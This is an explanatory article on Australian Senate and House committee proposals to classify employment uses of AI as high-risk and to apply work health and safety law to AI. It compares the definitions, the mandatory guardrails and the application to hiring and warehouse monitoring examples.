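# Australian parliamentary proposals to classify workplace AI as high-risk

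## The two inquiries and what they recommended

Two Australian parliamentary committees, one in the Senate in November 2024 and one in the House of Representatives in February 2025, recommended that the federal government treat artificial intelligence (AI) in employment as high-risk. Both also looked to work health and safety law to address the harm AI can do to workers, but in different ways. High-risk AI is a proposed legal category for uses of AI, or models, that would be subject to mandatory duties because of the harm they could do. Australian law had no such category when the committees reported.

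The proposals concern anyone whose job application, roster or dismissal is handled by software. About a third of Australian employers use AI or automated selection tools in recruitment, according to *Additional challenges*, a chapter of the Australian Parliament's report on the House inquiry. At Services Australia, the federal welfare agency, the Merit Protection Commissioner found unintended problems with the AI and automated tools used in large-scale recruitment for senior positions, and several promotions were later overturned for lack of merit. Nicole McPherson of the Finance Sector Union described an insurer that had used AI to change its rosters and then could not tell union members what data the changes were based on or why they were necessary. Associate Professor Alysia Blackham told the committee that many workers learn of such a system only after it has affected them or they have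 lost their jobs. Much of this evidence is testimony, a good part of it from unions, and the committee conceded in the report's *Introduction* that data on automated decisions in employment were only starting to become available.

A parliamentary committee takes evidence and makes recommendations, but it cannot make law, and the government need not follow its advice. The Australian Government later responded to the House report theme by theme. In November 2026 a third committee, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made more than 40 further recommendations, including earlier consultation with workers before AI tools are introduced. Dynamic Business noted in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* that none of these had become law either.

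### The government's three options in September 2024

Both committees worked alongside a government consultation on AI that began in June 2023. In January 2024 the government acknowledged that existing law did not adequately address the risks. In September the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a paper proposing ten "mandatory guardrails", or duties, for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. Developers build or supply AI systems and deployers use them, so in a workplace the deployer is usually the employer. The paper also proposed a definition of high-risk AI, according to the government's notice of its release. The government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard at about the same time.

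The department set out three ways to make the guardrails binding:

1. Adapt existing laws, writing the guardrails into each of them.
2. Pass a framework law, with matching amendments to existing Acts.
3. Pass a single new AI Act for the whole economy (known as Option 3).

The choice matters a good deal to employers because the first route would spread AI duties across the statutes on employment, privacy, discrimination and other areas, each with its own regulator, while the third would put the core duties in one place. Public comment closed on 4 October 2024, and the industry minister, Ed Husic, had said that a new AI Act was possible, as TechRepublic reported in *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*. The government had not chosen a route when either committee reported.

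### The Senate committee

The Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. The committee's terms of reference included bias, democracy, the environment and the growth of an Australian AI industry. They did not mention work, but the subject came up in the evidence. Tony Sheldon, a Labor senator from New South Wales, chaired the committee. Labor held two of the six seats, the Coalition held two, and a Green and an independent held one each. The committee received 245 public submissions and held six hearings. The Senate extended its deadline from September to 26 November so that the committee could consider the effects of AI on the United States election.

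The Australian Parliament's *Final report* (2024) makes thirteen recommendations, six of which concern AI at work. Recommendation 1 calls for new, dedicated legislation on high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, in line with Option 3. The full report of the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) gives the reasoning. The committee rejected the first option because it would produce siloed and inconsistent rules. It saw merit in both of the others, but feared that without a whole-of-economy law some rights would "fall through the cracks" as Parliament reformed one statute at a time. It acknowledged that a single Act might duplicate existing law, but thought the wider coverage justified that risk. As well as passing the new Act, Parliament would need to amend existing legislation in areas the committee named, including industrial relations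 and work health and safety.

Recommendation 2 would have the Act define high-risk uses by principles, supplemented by a non-exhaustive list of named uses. The committee argued that a list alone would miss new uses as the technology changed, and that principles alone would leave businesses unsure whether the rules applied to them. Recommendation 3 would explicitly add general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to the list. This is an odd entry in a list of uses, since a general-purpose model is a product people can use for almost anything. The committee was concerned about the models' developers. It complained that they were secretive about training data and that Amazon, Meta and Google had avoided its questions, and it reasoned that firms able to build such models could afford to comply.

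In Recommendation 5, on employment, the committee said the final definition of high-risk AI should clearly include "the use of AI that impacts on the rights of people at work", whatever method the government chose. The department had suggested that a system which pre-fills payroll data from attendance records would probably not be high-risk. This concerned the committee because a payroll error can deprive a worker of income, and it concluded that classifying some workplace uses as high-risk while exempting others was itself risky. It also pointed to the imbalance of bargaining power between employers and employees, and to how little workers can know about the systems that govern their working lives.

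In recommendation 6, the committee asked the government to "extend and apply" the existing safety law framework to the risks of AI in workplaces. That framework consists mostly of the model work health and safety (WHS) laws, a template that every Australian jurisdiction except Victoria has adopted (Victoria has similar duties of its own). The main duty under these laws falls on the "person conducting a business or undertaking" (PCBU), usually the employer. Safe Work Australia, a national body of governments, unions and employer groups, develops the template but does not enforce it. The committee favoured this approach because safety law already requires employers to look for risks and reduce them, and to consult their workforce as they do so. Trade unions, local AI vendors and workplace lawyers had supported the idea in evidence.

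In Recommendation 7, the committee called on the government to consult thoroughly with workers, employers and their organisations about whether further regulation is necessary and what form it should take. The recommendation would not require employers to consult staff before installing a system. The committee said it had run out of time to examine job losses, algorithmic management and new rights against surveillance, and left them to the House inquiry, which was already under way.

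The other seven recommendations cover Australian AI capability, copyright and payment for creative workers, automated decisions under privacy law and in government services, and the growth of AI infrastructure. The two Coalition senators, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, dissented, opposing recommendation 5 and conditionally supporting recommendation 6. The Greens and the independent senator David Pocock attached additional comments.

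### The House committee

The second inquiry dealt entirely with work. The House Standing Committee on Employment, Education and Training, chaired by Labor member Lisa Chesters, adopted an inquiry into the digital transformation of workplaces on 9 April 2024, after a referral from Tony Burke, then Minister for Employment and Workplace Relations. The Australian Parliament's *Terms of Reference* include managerial prerogative, workers' ability to organise, procedural fairness and dignity at work. The committee received 66 submissions, held 11 public hearings, and visited a Woolworths distribution centre and a data centre in Melbourne. It tabled its report, with 21 recommendations, on 11 February 2025, according to the Australian Parliament's *'The Future of Work' report released* (2025). Neither that announcement nor Chesters's summary in the Australian Parliament's *Foreword* mentions a dissent.

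Many of the committee's recommendations would take effect through the Fair Work Act 2009, the main federal law on employment conditions, dismissal, consultation and bargaining. The Act forbids employers from taking adverse action against workers or applicants on grounds such as race, sex or age, whether or not software is involved. The Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, settles disputes under the Act.

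Under Recommendation 1 of the Australian Parliament's *The Future of Work* (2025), the government should classify AI systems "used for employment related purposes" as high-risk. The committee's examples were recruitment, referral, hiring, remuneration, promotion, training, apprenticeship, transfer and termination. The government should also adopt and implement the department's mandatory guardrails, and add more industry representatives to the department's AI Expert Group, particularly from high-risk industries. The recommendation does not specify which of the three legislative routes the government should take.

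Recommendation 2 is that the government review the Fair Work Act to ensure that it covers decisions made with AI and automated decision-making (ADM), and that employers remain liable for them. ADM is the use of software to make all or a substantial part of a decision, with or without AI. The review could therefore cover a rostering program that follows fixed rules and doesn't learn from data, which could fall outside recommendation 1 because that classification is limited to "AI systems".

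Recommendation 15 is the most concrete. The committee asked for amendments to the Fair Work Act that would:

- require every organisation using AI or ADM to disclose this to current and prospective workers, and to customers
- create a legal right to an explanation, on the European model
- ban the use of such systems for final decisions without any human oversight, especially in human resources.

An applicant rejected by a screening program would therefore be entitled to know that the program existed and to ask for reasons. The ban's effect is harder to judge. It would cover only decisions made "without any human oversight", so an employer might avoid it simply by having a manager approve whatever the software proposed, unless the amended Act said what oversight must involve.

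Recommendation 18, which had no counterpart in the Senate committee's report, would strengthen employers' duty to consult their staff about "major workplace changes". Consultation would start before a new technology arrives and continue during and after its introduction. It should cover whether the technology suits its purpose and whether it puts workers at an undue disadvantage. The most important uncertainty in the present law is when the duty begins. An employer first decides whether a new AI system will affect workers significantly enough to count as a major change, and workers who disagree must take the dispute to the Commission. The recommendation keeps the phrase "major workplace changes", so a stronger duty would not by itself remove this uncertainty.

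Recommendation 20 concerns algorithmic bias, the tendency of a system to reproduce unfairness in its training data or design. The committee had heard about an Amazon recruitment tool, since abandoned, that learnt from ten years of mostly male applications and marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The committee wanted the government to require both developers and deployers to take measures such as more diverse training data, rules for user prompts and regular, mandatory independent audits. Employers that buy a finished hiring tool can seldom change its training data, so the audits would probably affect them most.

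In recommendation 13, the committee asked the government to work with Safe Work Australia on a code of practice that identifies and addresses the health and safety risks of AI and ADM. The code would include "limits on the use of AI and ADM" to reduce psychosocial risks, which come from features of work that can harm mental health, such as excessive workload, low job control or intrusive surveillance. The evidence for the recommendation is in *Data, privacy and surveillance*, another chapter of the Australian Parliament's report. According to surveys, 60 to 70 per cent of workplaces use digital surveillance. Witnesses described home-care workers tracked from one job to the next and delivery drivers who sped or skipped breaks to meet targets set by software.

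The remaining recommendations cover worker data and surveillance, the National Employment Standards and modern awards (which set minimum conditions), skills and small-business support, job displacement, intellectual property, the capacity of the workplace regulators, and a wider duty to prevent discrimination.

### How the two reports differ

| | Senate committee, November 2024 | House committee, February 2025 |
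|---|---|---|
| What would be high-risk | Uses of AI that affect rights at work; also general-purpose models | AI systems with an employment purpose |
| Wording | "impacts on the rights of people at work" | "used for employment related purposes", with nine examples |
| Through which law | A new AI Act (Option 3) | The mandatory guardrails, by no specified route, plus changes to the Fair Work Act |
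| Request on safety law | Extend and apply the existing framework to AI risks | Develop a code of practice with Safe Work Australia |

Only the Senate committee asked for safety duties to be extended to AI, and this point, in the last row, is where people most often confuse the two reports. The House committee asked for a code of practice, an approved document that says how to meet a safety duty but creates no new one. It could ask for a code because Safe Work Australia had told it that the ordinary duty to manage risk applies to new software just as it applies to the guarding of machinery. On that view, the law already covers AI and employers lack only detail. The Senate committee's phrase "extend and apply" is less clear, because "extend" suggests a gap in the law and "apply" suggests there is none. The committee did not identify a provision that falls short.

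The two definitions of high-risk AI would also differ in borderline cases. The House committee named recruitment and hiring, so job applicants are plainly covered, but its examples omit rostering and performance monitoring, which would have to fall under the definition's general wording. Under the Senate committee's wording, a roster that cuts someone's hours may well affect that person's rights at work, but an applicant is not yet "at work", so a narrow reading could exclude people rejected by screening software.

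## What high-risk would mean for AI in employment decisions

Both committees took the idea of high-risk AI from a test that the government published for comment in September 2024. It is in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the paper that proposed the mandatory guardrails. Under this test, an organisation would judge its own use of AI by considering the risk of:

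- unjustified harm to a person's rights under Australian human rights law or Australia's international obligations
- harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety
- legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person
- harm to groups of people, or to the collective rights of cultural groups
- harm to the Australian economy, society, environment or rule of law.

It would also have to consider how severe and extensive the harm could be, which is meant to exclude minor uses. That includes how many people the harm would affect, whether some groups would suffer more than others, how likely the harm is, and how well any safeguards work. Considering safeguards creates a problem, because an employer could argue that its own precautions bring a hiring tool below the threshold, and so escape the rules that would require precautions.

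The Australian Information Industry Association found the test too vague. In its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High Risk AI Settings* (2024), it asked whether a use would be high-risk if it met one of the principles, several or all of them. If one were enough, it argued, the principles on human rights and on the wider economy could cover low-risk uses, and it saw no clear measure of severity to exclude them. The department had told organisations to consider the principles "as a whole", which leaves unclear how many a use must meet.

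The two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, disagreed, arguing in *Dissenting report* that sufficiently robust principles would make a list of high-risk uses redundant because they would already cover everything on it. The principles may cover the same uses, but the association's complaint was about certainty. A business that sees "recruitment" on a list knows that using AI for recruitment is high-risk without having to weigh six considerations.

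The department proposed a separate rule that would apply the guardrails to all general-purpose AI models, because nobody can foresee all their uses.

### Where the wordings come from

The House committee reused nine examples of employment uses that appear, in the same order, in the department's summary of what the European Union (EU) and Canada treat as high-risk. The department was asking whether those uses should count as high-risk in Australia too. The wording originated in Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025.

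The Canadian bill covered AI in matters relating to "determinations in respect of employment". The department shortened this to "employment matters", and the House committee wrote "employment related purposes". Both later versions drop the word "determinations", an important change because the definition no longer requires a decision about a worker.

Under the Senate committee's wording, whether AI is high-risk depends on its effect on workers' rights. The committee's recommendation refers to AI that "impacts" on people's rights at work, but its reasoning, in the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*, was slightly broader and would include any use that "may impact" those rights. An employer assessing a new system can only know what it may do, so the difference could decide whether the duties apply before or after someone suffers harm.

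The EU's AI Act is more detailed. According to the department's summary, its employment entry covers systems for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, and for decisions about the terms of work, promotion and termination. It also covers systems that allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, or that monitor and evaluate performance, neither of which the House committee named. The Act exempts systems that only carry out a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment, unless they profile individuals. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

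### Five test cases

Neither Australian wording is law, so no court has interpreted either one. The table gives the most natural reading of each, assuming the software counts as AI.

| Use | House wording | Senate wording | EU entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that ranks CVs | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Automated rostering | Probably covered | Probably covered | Depends on how the system assigns work |
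| Pace monitoring in a warehouse | Probably covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Chatbot that drafts a job advertisement | Covered, if read literally | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Manager who asks a general-purpose model whom to dismiss | Covered | Covered, if the manager acts on the answer | Unclear |

The House list includes both recruitment and hiring. The department considered a CV scanner high-risk if it determines whether a person is suitable for a job. A CV-ranking tool leaves that decision to a recruiter, but a recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 500 applications has in effect let the tool reject the other 480. It is unclear whether applicants count as people "at work" under the Senate wording. The committee probably meant to include them, because it cited the department's CV scanner as a use that could be high-risk.

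**Rostering.** The department thought that an automated roster could be high-risk, for example if it ignored an employee's caring duties. The House wording would cover automated rosters only through its general words, so the Senate wording fits better. The Shop, Distributive and Allied Employees' Association, a retail union, told the Senate committee that rostering by app does not allow for the consultation that legislation, awards and many enterprise agreements require. It said that casual staff have to check the app constantly for shifts. If a system deprives workers of consultation they are entitled to, it affects their rights at work. The EU entry might not cover software that builds rosters from forecasts of customer numbers, because it does not allocate work based on personal behaviour or traits.

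If high-risk AI is defined by its effect on workers' rights, the definition covers pace monitoring only when it affects rights workers already have. The Senate committee left open whether workers need new rights against excessive surveillance. If an employer uses pace data to dismiss people, the system clearly affects their rights. If it only displays each worker's speed on a screen, the employer could argue that, safety law aside, it affects none. The department would have considered how the employer uses the results, and thought monitoring might be high-risk where it leads to consequential decisions about someone's job.

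The House wording looks too broad where AI is used to draft a job advertisement. It lists recruitment and sets no threshold of severity, so a café owner who asks a chatbot to tidy up an advertisement would be using high-risk AI. The EU entry covers placing targeted advertisements, which affects who hears about a job, but does not mention writing them. Restoring the Canadian word "determinations" would probably exclude the chatbot from the House definition while keeping CV ranking and dismissal in it.

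**Advice on dismissal.** Termination is on the House list, and dismissal clearly affects rights at work. The EU entry is harder to apply because it covers systems "intended to be used" for such decisions, and the developer of a general chatbot may not have intended that use. The department's test would also cover foreseeable uses. The main difficulty is determining who must comply. The department defined a deployer as anyone who "supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service", including for internal purposes. If a manager consulted a chatbot on a private account, it is doubtful that the employer deployed it, and the employer could hardly have assessed the risk beforehand.

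### A CV-ranking tool under the ten guardrails

Suppose that an employer buys a CV-ranking tool and the law classifies it as high-risk. The department proposed to divide the duties according to who has the information and control to deal with each risk. For this tool, the division would look roughly like this:

| Guardrail | Developer | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish its compliance strategy, responsibilities and staff training | Publish who oversees the tool in use |
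| 2. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks such as bias | Follow the instructions and manage the risks of its own hiring process |
| 3. Data governance | Check, record and secure the training data | Do the same for any data it adds |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test accuracy and fairness, and refine the tool later | Watch the rankings for new risks |
| 5. Human oversight | Design the tool so that recruiters can understand it and intervene | Train recruiters to interpret the rankings and know their limits |
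| 6. Informing people | Build in labels for AI-generated content where feasible | Tell applicants that it uses AI to make decisions about them |
| 7. Challenge | No specific duty | Set up a way for rejected applicants to complain |
| 8. Sharing information | Explain the tool's capabilities, risks and limits to the employer | Report adverse incidents to the developer |
| 9. Records | Document the data, design and testing | Document how it uses the tool |
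| 10. Conformity assessment | Show that the tool complies before anyone uses it | Possibly repeat the assessment after retraining or changing the tool |

The developer would be responsible for most of the technical work. The employer's main new duties would be to tell applicants about the tool, handle their complaints and train the recruiters who use it. Those duties could grow considerably if the employer retrained the tool on its own past hires. The EU treats a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system as the developer, and the department asked for views on when Australia should do so.

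The department also left open whether the developer, an outside assessor or a regulator would carry out the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the guardrails. Enforcement would depend on which of the three legislative options the government chose.

### What the House committee would add

Four of the House committee's other requests, on disclosure, explanation, bias audits and human oversight, go further than the guardrails in some respect. For example, the disclosure duty in guardrail 6 covers people affected by high-risk AI, while the committee's would apply at any level of risk.

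Guardrail 7 would oblige an employer to give people enough information to make a meaningful complaint. The committee preferred a legal right to an explanation, which would tell a job applicant more than where the tool had ranked her. The Australian Parliament's House report describes the European model as letting a worker find out how a system used data to produce an output, and how that output led to a decision. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) similarly asked that workers know "how, why, and by whom" a decision was made.

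The bias audits would have to be independent, whereas under the guardrails a developer might be able to certify its own tool.

Guardrail 5 sets a higher standard for human overseers than the committee's ban does, because it requires them to have the qualifications to interpret the system's output and judge its accuracy. Where it is impractical for someone to step in before a decision takes effect, a person must instead be able to review the decision afterwards and reverse it. Industry disagrees less on human oversight than on other points. The Tech Council of Australia told the House inquiry that fully automated systems should not replace human decisions in high-risk situations likely to have a significant effect on people's lives or rights.

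### The evidence of harm

The argument for classifying these uses as high-risk depends on three premises: that employment decisions that rely on AI can do serious harm, that workers find this harm hard to see or contest, and that duties that apply before harm occurs would reduce it at an acceptable cost.

The House committee wrote that employers' decisions can have "life-altering impacts on workers and their families", as HR Leader reported. It is hard to establish how often AI makes these decisions worse, but the Amazon recruitment tool and the overturned promotions at Services Australia show that it can. The House report gives further examples from video interviews. The QUT Centre for Decent Work, a university research centre, explained that some tools score facial expressions, speaking patterns and tone of voice, which puts people with speech impairments at a disadvantage. Basic Rights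 Queensland, a legal service, described a recruitment process in which women with certain disabilities lost points in this way.

The committee also cited a study in which 86 per cent of "AI leaders" acknowledged that their systems had produced biased outcomes. This suggests that bias is common, but the figure covers AI systems in general and doesn't distinguish those that produced one biased result from those that produce them every day. The evidence supports the claim that a hiring tool can do serious harm. It doesn't show whether the average tool does more harm than the process it replaces, because none of it compares the tools with human recruiters, who also discriminate.

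For people already in work, the concern is mostly about control. *Digital Transformation of Workplaces* (Centre for Future Work, Australia Institute, 2024) argued that organisations have mostly used algorithmic systems to control workers rather than to enable them, which has made work more intense and reduced autonomy. The Victorian Trades Hall Council, a union body, cited research on more than 20,000 European managers at firms that used algorithmic management. The council said the harm to workers' wellbeing from lost autonomy and variety possibly outweighed the gains in efficiency.

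The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (ACCI) gave the Senate committee a more optimistic view, citing an International Labour Organization estimate that AI could fully automate only 2.3 per cent of jobs worldwide but boost 13 per cent. It expected job quality to improve as a result. These figures are relevant to fears of mass unemployment but have little bearing on whether a screening tool treats a particular applicant fairly, which is what the classification is about.

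### Whether workers can see and contest it

The evidence for this premise is stronger. The House committee relied on research by Dr Natalie Sheard into employers that use AI hiring systems. She found that these businesses:

- did not know about Australia's voluntary AI Ethics Framework
- did not understand the systems' risks and limitations
- had not carried out comprehensive risk or impact assessments
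- had not set up ways to monitor and evaluate the systems
- did not meaningfully tell applicants that they were using AI.

The committee did not report how many businesses the researcher had studied, so her findings are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does. An applicant who doesn't know that software screened her application has no reason to suspect it of discrimination. Asking the employer may not help either if the employer doesn't understand the tool. The Finance Sector Union's example of an insurer that could not explain its AI-generated rosters suggests that existing employees have the same problem. Associate Professor Alysia Blackham added that no one can understand how a system reaches its decisions unless its developers design it to be explainable.

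Consulting workers might reveal problems earlier, but Professor Nicholas Davis of the Human Technology Institute told the Senate committee that it rarely happens. His institute's research in nursing, retail and the public service found that workers were "invisible bystanders" to the introduction of AI.

Industry groups replied that Australia already has laws against these harms. McGrath and Reynolds cited a submission from the Digital Industry Group, which represents digital platforms, urging the government to clarify and strengthen existing rules before enacting any specific to AI. The Fair Work Act's ban on discrimination applies to hiring software, but applicants can't rely on it until they find out that something went wrong. The department recognised this when it listed difficulties of proof among the gaps in current law.

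### Whether duties in advance are worth the cost

This is the weakest premise because the guardrails have never been in force, so nobody has been able to measure their effect. The department argued by analogy with products such as medicines, on which Australia already imposes safety obligations before they reach the market. It also argued that prevention spares people "lengthy, often costly, litigation" after the event.

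The ACTU gave the Senate committee data showing that, among workplaces that had adopted AI, those with works councils, union representation or safety structures were less likely to expose workers to heavy loads, high noise or long hours. This is a correlation, and firms that consult their staff may be safer for other reasons. It is also evidence for consultation, not for the testing and record-keeping that make up much of the guardrails.

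The department conceded that keeping records can be a major burden, especially for small and medium-sized businesses, and suggested letting them file less detailed documents, as the EU does. McGrath and Reynolds thought the cost too high. They pointed to forecasts that AI could create 200,000 jobs and add up to $115 billion a year to the economy. The dollar figure matches the top of a range of $45 billion to $115 billion that the department took from a 2023 report by Microsoft and the Tech Council. That range covers AI's possible contribution to the whole economy, so it is of little use in estimating the cost of regulating AI in hiring and dismissal. On the costs of bias, the House committee cited World Economic Forum research which found that, of organisations that had relied on biased AI models, 62 per cent lost revenue and 35 per cent faced lawsuits or similar claims. Those figures cover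 only organisations that had already used biased models, so they do not show that the average employer would save money by complying.

The senators objected mainly to the recommendation's breadth. They did not accept that every use of AI by "people at work" was high-risk, and they feared that blanket rules would weaken the requirements for the uses that were. This overstates the recommendation, which covered only AI that affects workers' rights, but the majority's reasoning gives their concern some basis. The majority had warned against trying to "pick and choose" among workplace uses and would not accept even pre-filled payroll data as low-risk. An exemption for narrow procedural tasks, like the EU's, would answer much of the objection, but it would also let through the kind of payroll error that worried the majority.

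The business lobby was harsher about the House report. It warned that some of the changes would increase "union power by stifling innovation", according to InnovationAus' *Committee calls for sweeping changes to workplace AI rules*. ACCI and the Business Council of Australia complained of red tape and lost productivity, according to OHS Reps' *AI and the Future of Work*, a page from the union side. Part of the dispute is about who runs the workplace. ACCI told the House inquiry that the employment tribunal should not interfere with an employer's right to manage its business. The dissenting senators opposed any requirement for businesses to consult employees about innovating with AI, as long as the businesses follow the relevant laws. The Business Council acknowledged that failing to consult workers damages a firm's performance and reputation, but its evidence supports consultation only as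 good management, not as a legal duty.

Duplication of existing law is a more serious problem where the proposals apply to employers than where they apply to developers. An employer that buys a biased hiring tool is already subject to discrimination law, and some of the guardrails would overlap with what a careful employer does to comply. The department observed that many existing laws bind the businesses that use AI but not those that build it, and the House committee found it unclear whether a developer could be liable under the Fair Work Act for harm its system causes at work.

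## How work health and safety duties would apply to AI

Employers that use AI already have safety duties, whether or not Australia creates a high-risk category. Safe Work Australia confirmed this in guidance released on 23 July 2026. The agency said that under the model WHS laws, employers "have a duty to manage the risks arising ...", as quoted in Safety Solutions' *Safe Work Australia releases guidance on managing AI risks*. A proposal to "apply safety law to AI" can therefore mean enforcing existing duties, explaining them in a code of practice, or adding new ones.

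| | New duty? | Effect of a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing duties | No | An offence | The primary duty in the model WHS Act |
| Code of practice | No | Evidence that the employer breached an existing duty | The House committee's recommendation 13 |
| AI-specific duties | Yes, at least in form | An offence | The New South Wales Act of 2026 |

### What an employer must do

The primary duty in the model WHS Act requires a PCBU to ensure the health and safety of its workers, so far as is reasonably practicable. Workers include contractors and labour-hire staff as well as employees, and health includes psychological health. The PCBU must also ensure that its work does not put other people's health and safety at risk. For a new AI system, the duty involves four steps:

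1. Identify the hazards that the system could create or make worse.
2. Assess how likely each is to cause harm, and how serious the harm could be.
3. Eliminate the risk or, where that is not reasonably practicable, minimise it.
4. Review the controls, for example when they fail or before a change that is likely to bring new risks.

The last step matters more for software than for most machines because a supplier can quickly change how software behaves. Safe Work Australia warns in its guidance that changing an existing system can alter the risks, as installing a new one can, according to Food Processing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*.

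What is "reasonably practicable" depends on all the relevant circumstances, including five that the Act names:

- how likely the hazard or risk is to occur
- how much harm it could do
- what the PCBU knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and the ways of controlling it
- whether suitable controls are available
- after all of these, what the controls would cost, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

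The third factor is the hardest to apply to AI. An employer can't excuse itself by saying it never asked how its rostering software worked if a few questions to the supplier would have revealed the problem. But if the supplier doesn't know either, it is harder to say the employer ought to have known.

The PCBU must consult workers whom a system is likely to affect directly when it identifies hazards, chooses controls or proposes a change that may affect health or safety. It must share the relevant information, give workers a reasonable chance to respond and take their views into account, but they have no veto. The Victorian Trades Hall Council, a union body, told the Senate committee that involving workers in automation had improved safety, protected jobs and streamlined production in the Swedish mining industry, while British manufacturers that rushed automation laid people off and had to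 rehire them months later. Both examples concern automation in general.

Since 1 December 2025, Victoria's separate regulations have also required employers to identify psychosocial hazards and eliminate or manage them, according to LegalVision's *WHS and OHS Regulatory Update* (2025).

### Developers and the meaning of "plant"

The model Act also imposes duties on businesses that design, manufacture, import or supply "plant" for use at work. They must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the plant is without risks to health and safety. They must also arrange any necessary testing and pass on information about safe use.

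Whether these duties apply to an AI developer depends on whether software counts as "plant". The Act's definition includes machinery, equipment, appliances, containers, implements and tools, along with their components and anything fitted to them, but does not mention software. A warehouse robot is clearly plant, and the program that steers it is probably a component. A program that runs on a remote server and sends instructions to workers' headsets is harder to classify. The more natural reading excludes it because the other items on the list are physical objects, although it could be called a tool.

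On that reading, the business that wrote the software has no clear duty as a designer, and the employer is responsible for risks that it may be unable to correct. The mandatory guardrails would have dealt with this by giving developers most of the technical work. In evidence to the Senate committee, Michael Gately, chief executive of the Australian AI vendor Trellis Data, said the law should treat AI like a manufactured product, so that a developer whose system caused harm would have to fix it and pay compensation, as a car maker does for a defect. But compensation for defective products falls under liability law, and extending the safety framework to AI would not in itself provide it.

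### A warehouse where software sets the pace

Suppose software in a warehouse sets an hourly picking rate for each worker, based on past performance, and alerts a supervisor when someone falls behind. The psychosocial hazards include excessive job demands, low control over the work and intrusive surveillance. Unfair treatment is another if workers can't find out why the software flagged them. Hurrying also creates physical hazards, because workers are more likely to strain their backs or step in front of a forklift.

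The Victorian Trades Hall Council told the Senate committee that it was not uncommon for monitored Amazon warehouse workers to be warned for taking too long in the toilet or talking to colleagues. According to the Parliament of Australia chapter on this evidence, the French data protection authority fined Amazon €32 million in 2024 for "excessively intrusive" surveillance of warehouse workers. Amazon told the committee that it does not use the technology in Australia and would support "reasonable limits" on surveillance.

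To assess the risk, the employer could compare injuries, sick leave and resignations before and after a trial. It could also check whether the software flags older workers or those with a disability more often than others. Eliminating the risk might mean abandoning individual targets and using the software only to forecast how many staff each shift needs. If that is not reasonably practicable, the employer could:

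- cap the rate at a level that an ergonomist considers safe, whatever the fastest workers achieve
- stop the clock during toilet and rest breaks
- have a supervisor speak to a flagged worker before considering any discipline
- let workers see and correct the data about them
- test each update before it changes anyone's target.

Offering stress-management training and leaving the targets alone would be a poor substitute, because the source of the stress would remain.

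Workers in the warehouse can elect a health and safety representative, who can inspect the workplace, ask for information about risks and request a review of the controls. A representative who has completed the required training can also issue a provisional improvement notice, which requires the employer to fix a suspected breach, and can direct people to stop work, but only if they face a serious risk from immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard. Dangerous heat could meet that test, but stress that builds up over months often would not. A notice is therefore probably more useful than a stop-work direction for dealing with a picking rate.

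A government inspector can enter the warehouse, demand documents and order improvements, or prohibit an activity that poses a serious and imminent risk. SafeWork NSW, the New South Wales regulator, has issued a prohibition notice over psychosocial hazards, which can cause psychological harm, according to Allens' *Recent developments in work health and safety law* (2025). The representative and the inspector can both act before anyone is hurt, because an employer breaches the duty by exposing people to a risk it could reasonably have controlled. But they have to understand what the software is doing, which may be the greater obstacle.

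### A job applicant rejected by a biased tool

Suppose the same company uses a biased tool to screen applications, and the tool rejects a well-qualified woman. She is not yet a worker, because she has never carried out work for the company. The company's duty to other people covers her, but it protects only her health and safety, not the fair chance at a job and income that she has lost.

A regulator might argue that the rejection put the applicant's mental health at risk. This would be hard to establish, since people also find it distressing to be rejected for good reasons. It also would not address the discrimination, because the company could reduce the distress by sending a kinder rejection email while the tool continued to discriminate. The applicant has no safety representative, and even a successful prosecution would not get her the job or any damages, because the model Act gives individuals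 no right to sue for a breach.

Discrimination law suits her case better, but only if she finds out what happened, and the guardrails that come with a high-risk classification could help her do that.

In the warehouse, by contrast, the safety duty plainly applies to pace monitoring, but it is unclear whether the monitoring would be high-risk under the Senate committee's wording. The duty would also apply if the company replaced the software with a spreadsheet or a supervisor holding a stopwatch, because it depends on the risk and not on the technology. Classification and safety duties are therefore different remedies, and neither makes the other unnecessary.

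In remarks that the Senate committee quoted, Michael Harmer, chairman of Harmers Workplace Lawyers, said that all Australian legislation should follow the model of work health and safety law and require reasonably practicable steps to ensure "not just safety, but fairness". He argued that prescriptive law could not keep up with AI. Such a duty would protect job applicants, but it would be new, and courts would have to work out what fairness required with little help from existing safety cases.

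### What a code of practice would change

The House committee's request for a code was more modest. Safe Work Australia can develop a model code, but it has no legal force in a state or territory until the minister there approves it. A court hearing a prosecution may then treat the code as evidence of what people know about a hazard and how to control it, and rely on it to decide what was reasonably practicable. An employer can depart from the code if it can show that its own method is at least as safe. Queensland is stricter and requires a PCBU either to follow an approved code or to manage the risk to an equal or higher standard.

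A code might advise warehouse employers not to count toilet breaks against a worker's picking rate. An employer that ignored this advice would find it hard to argue that it didn't know of the risk or that nothing could be done about it.

A code is a more doubtful way to set the "limits on the use of AI and ADM" that the committee wanted. In most of the country, it could present a limit as the accepted way to control a risk, but it could not ban a use of AI. Safe Work Australia's 2022 model code on psychosocial hazards already covers workload and job control. An AI code would be most useful on matters that the 2022 code does not cover in detail, such as testing a system before use, questioning the supplier and managing updates.

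The July 2026 guidance has less legal weight than a code. A prosecutor could still argue that the employer should have read it, but the Act gives it no special status as evidence.

### The argument for going further

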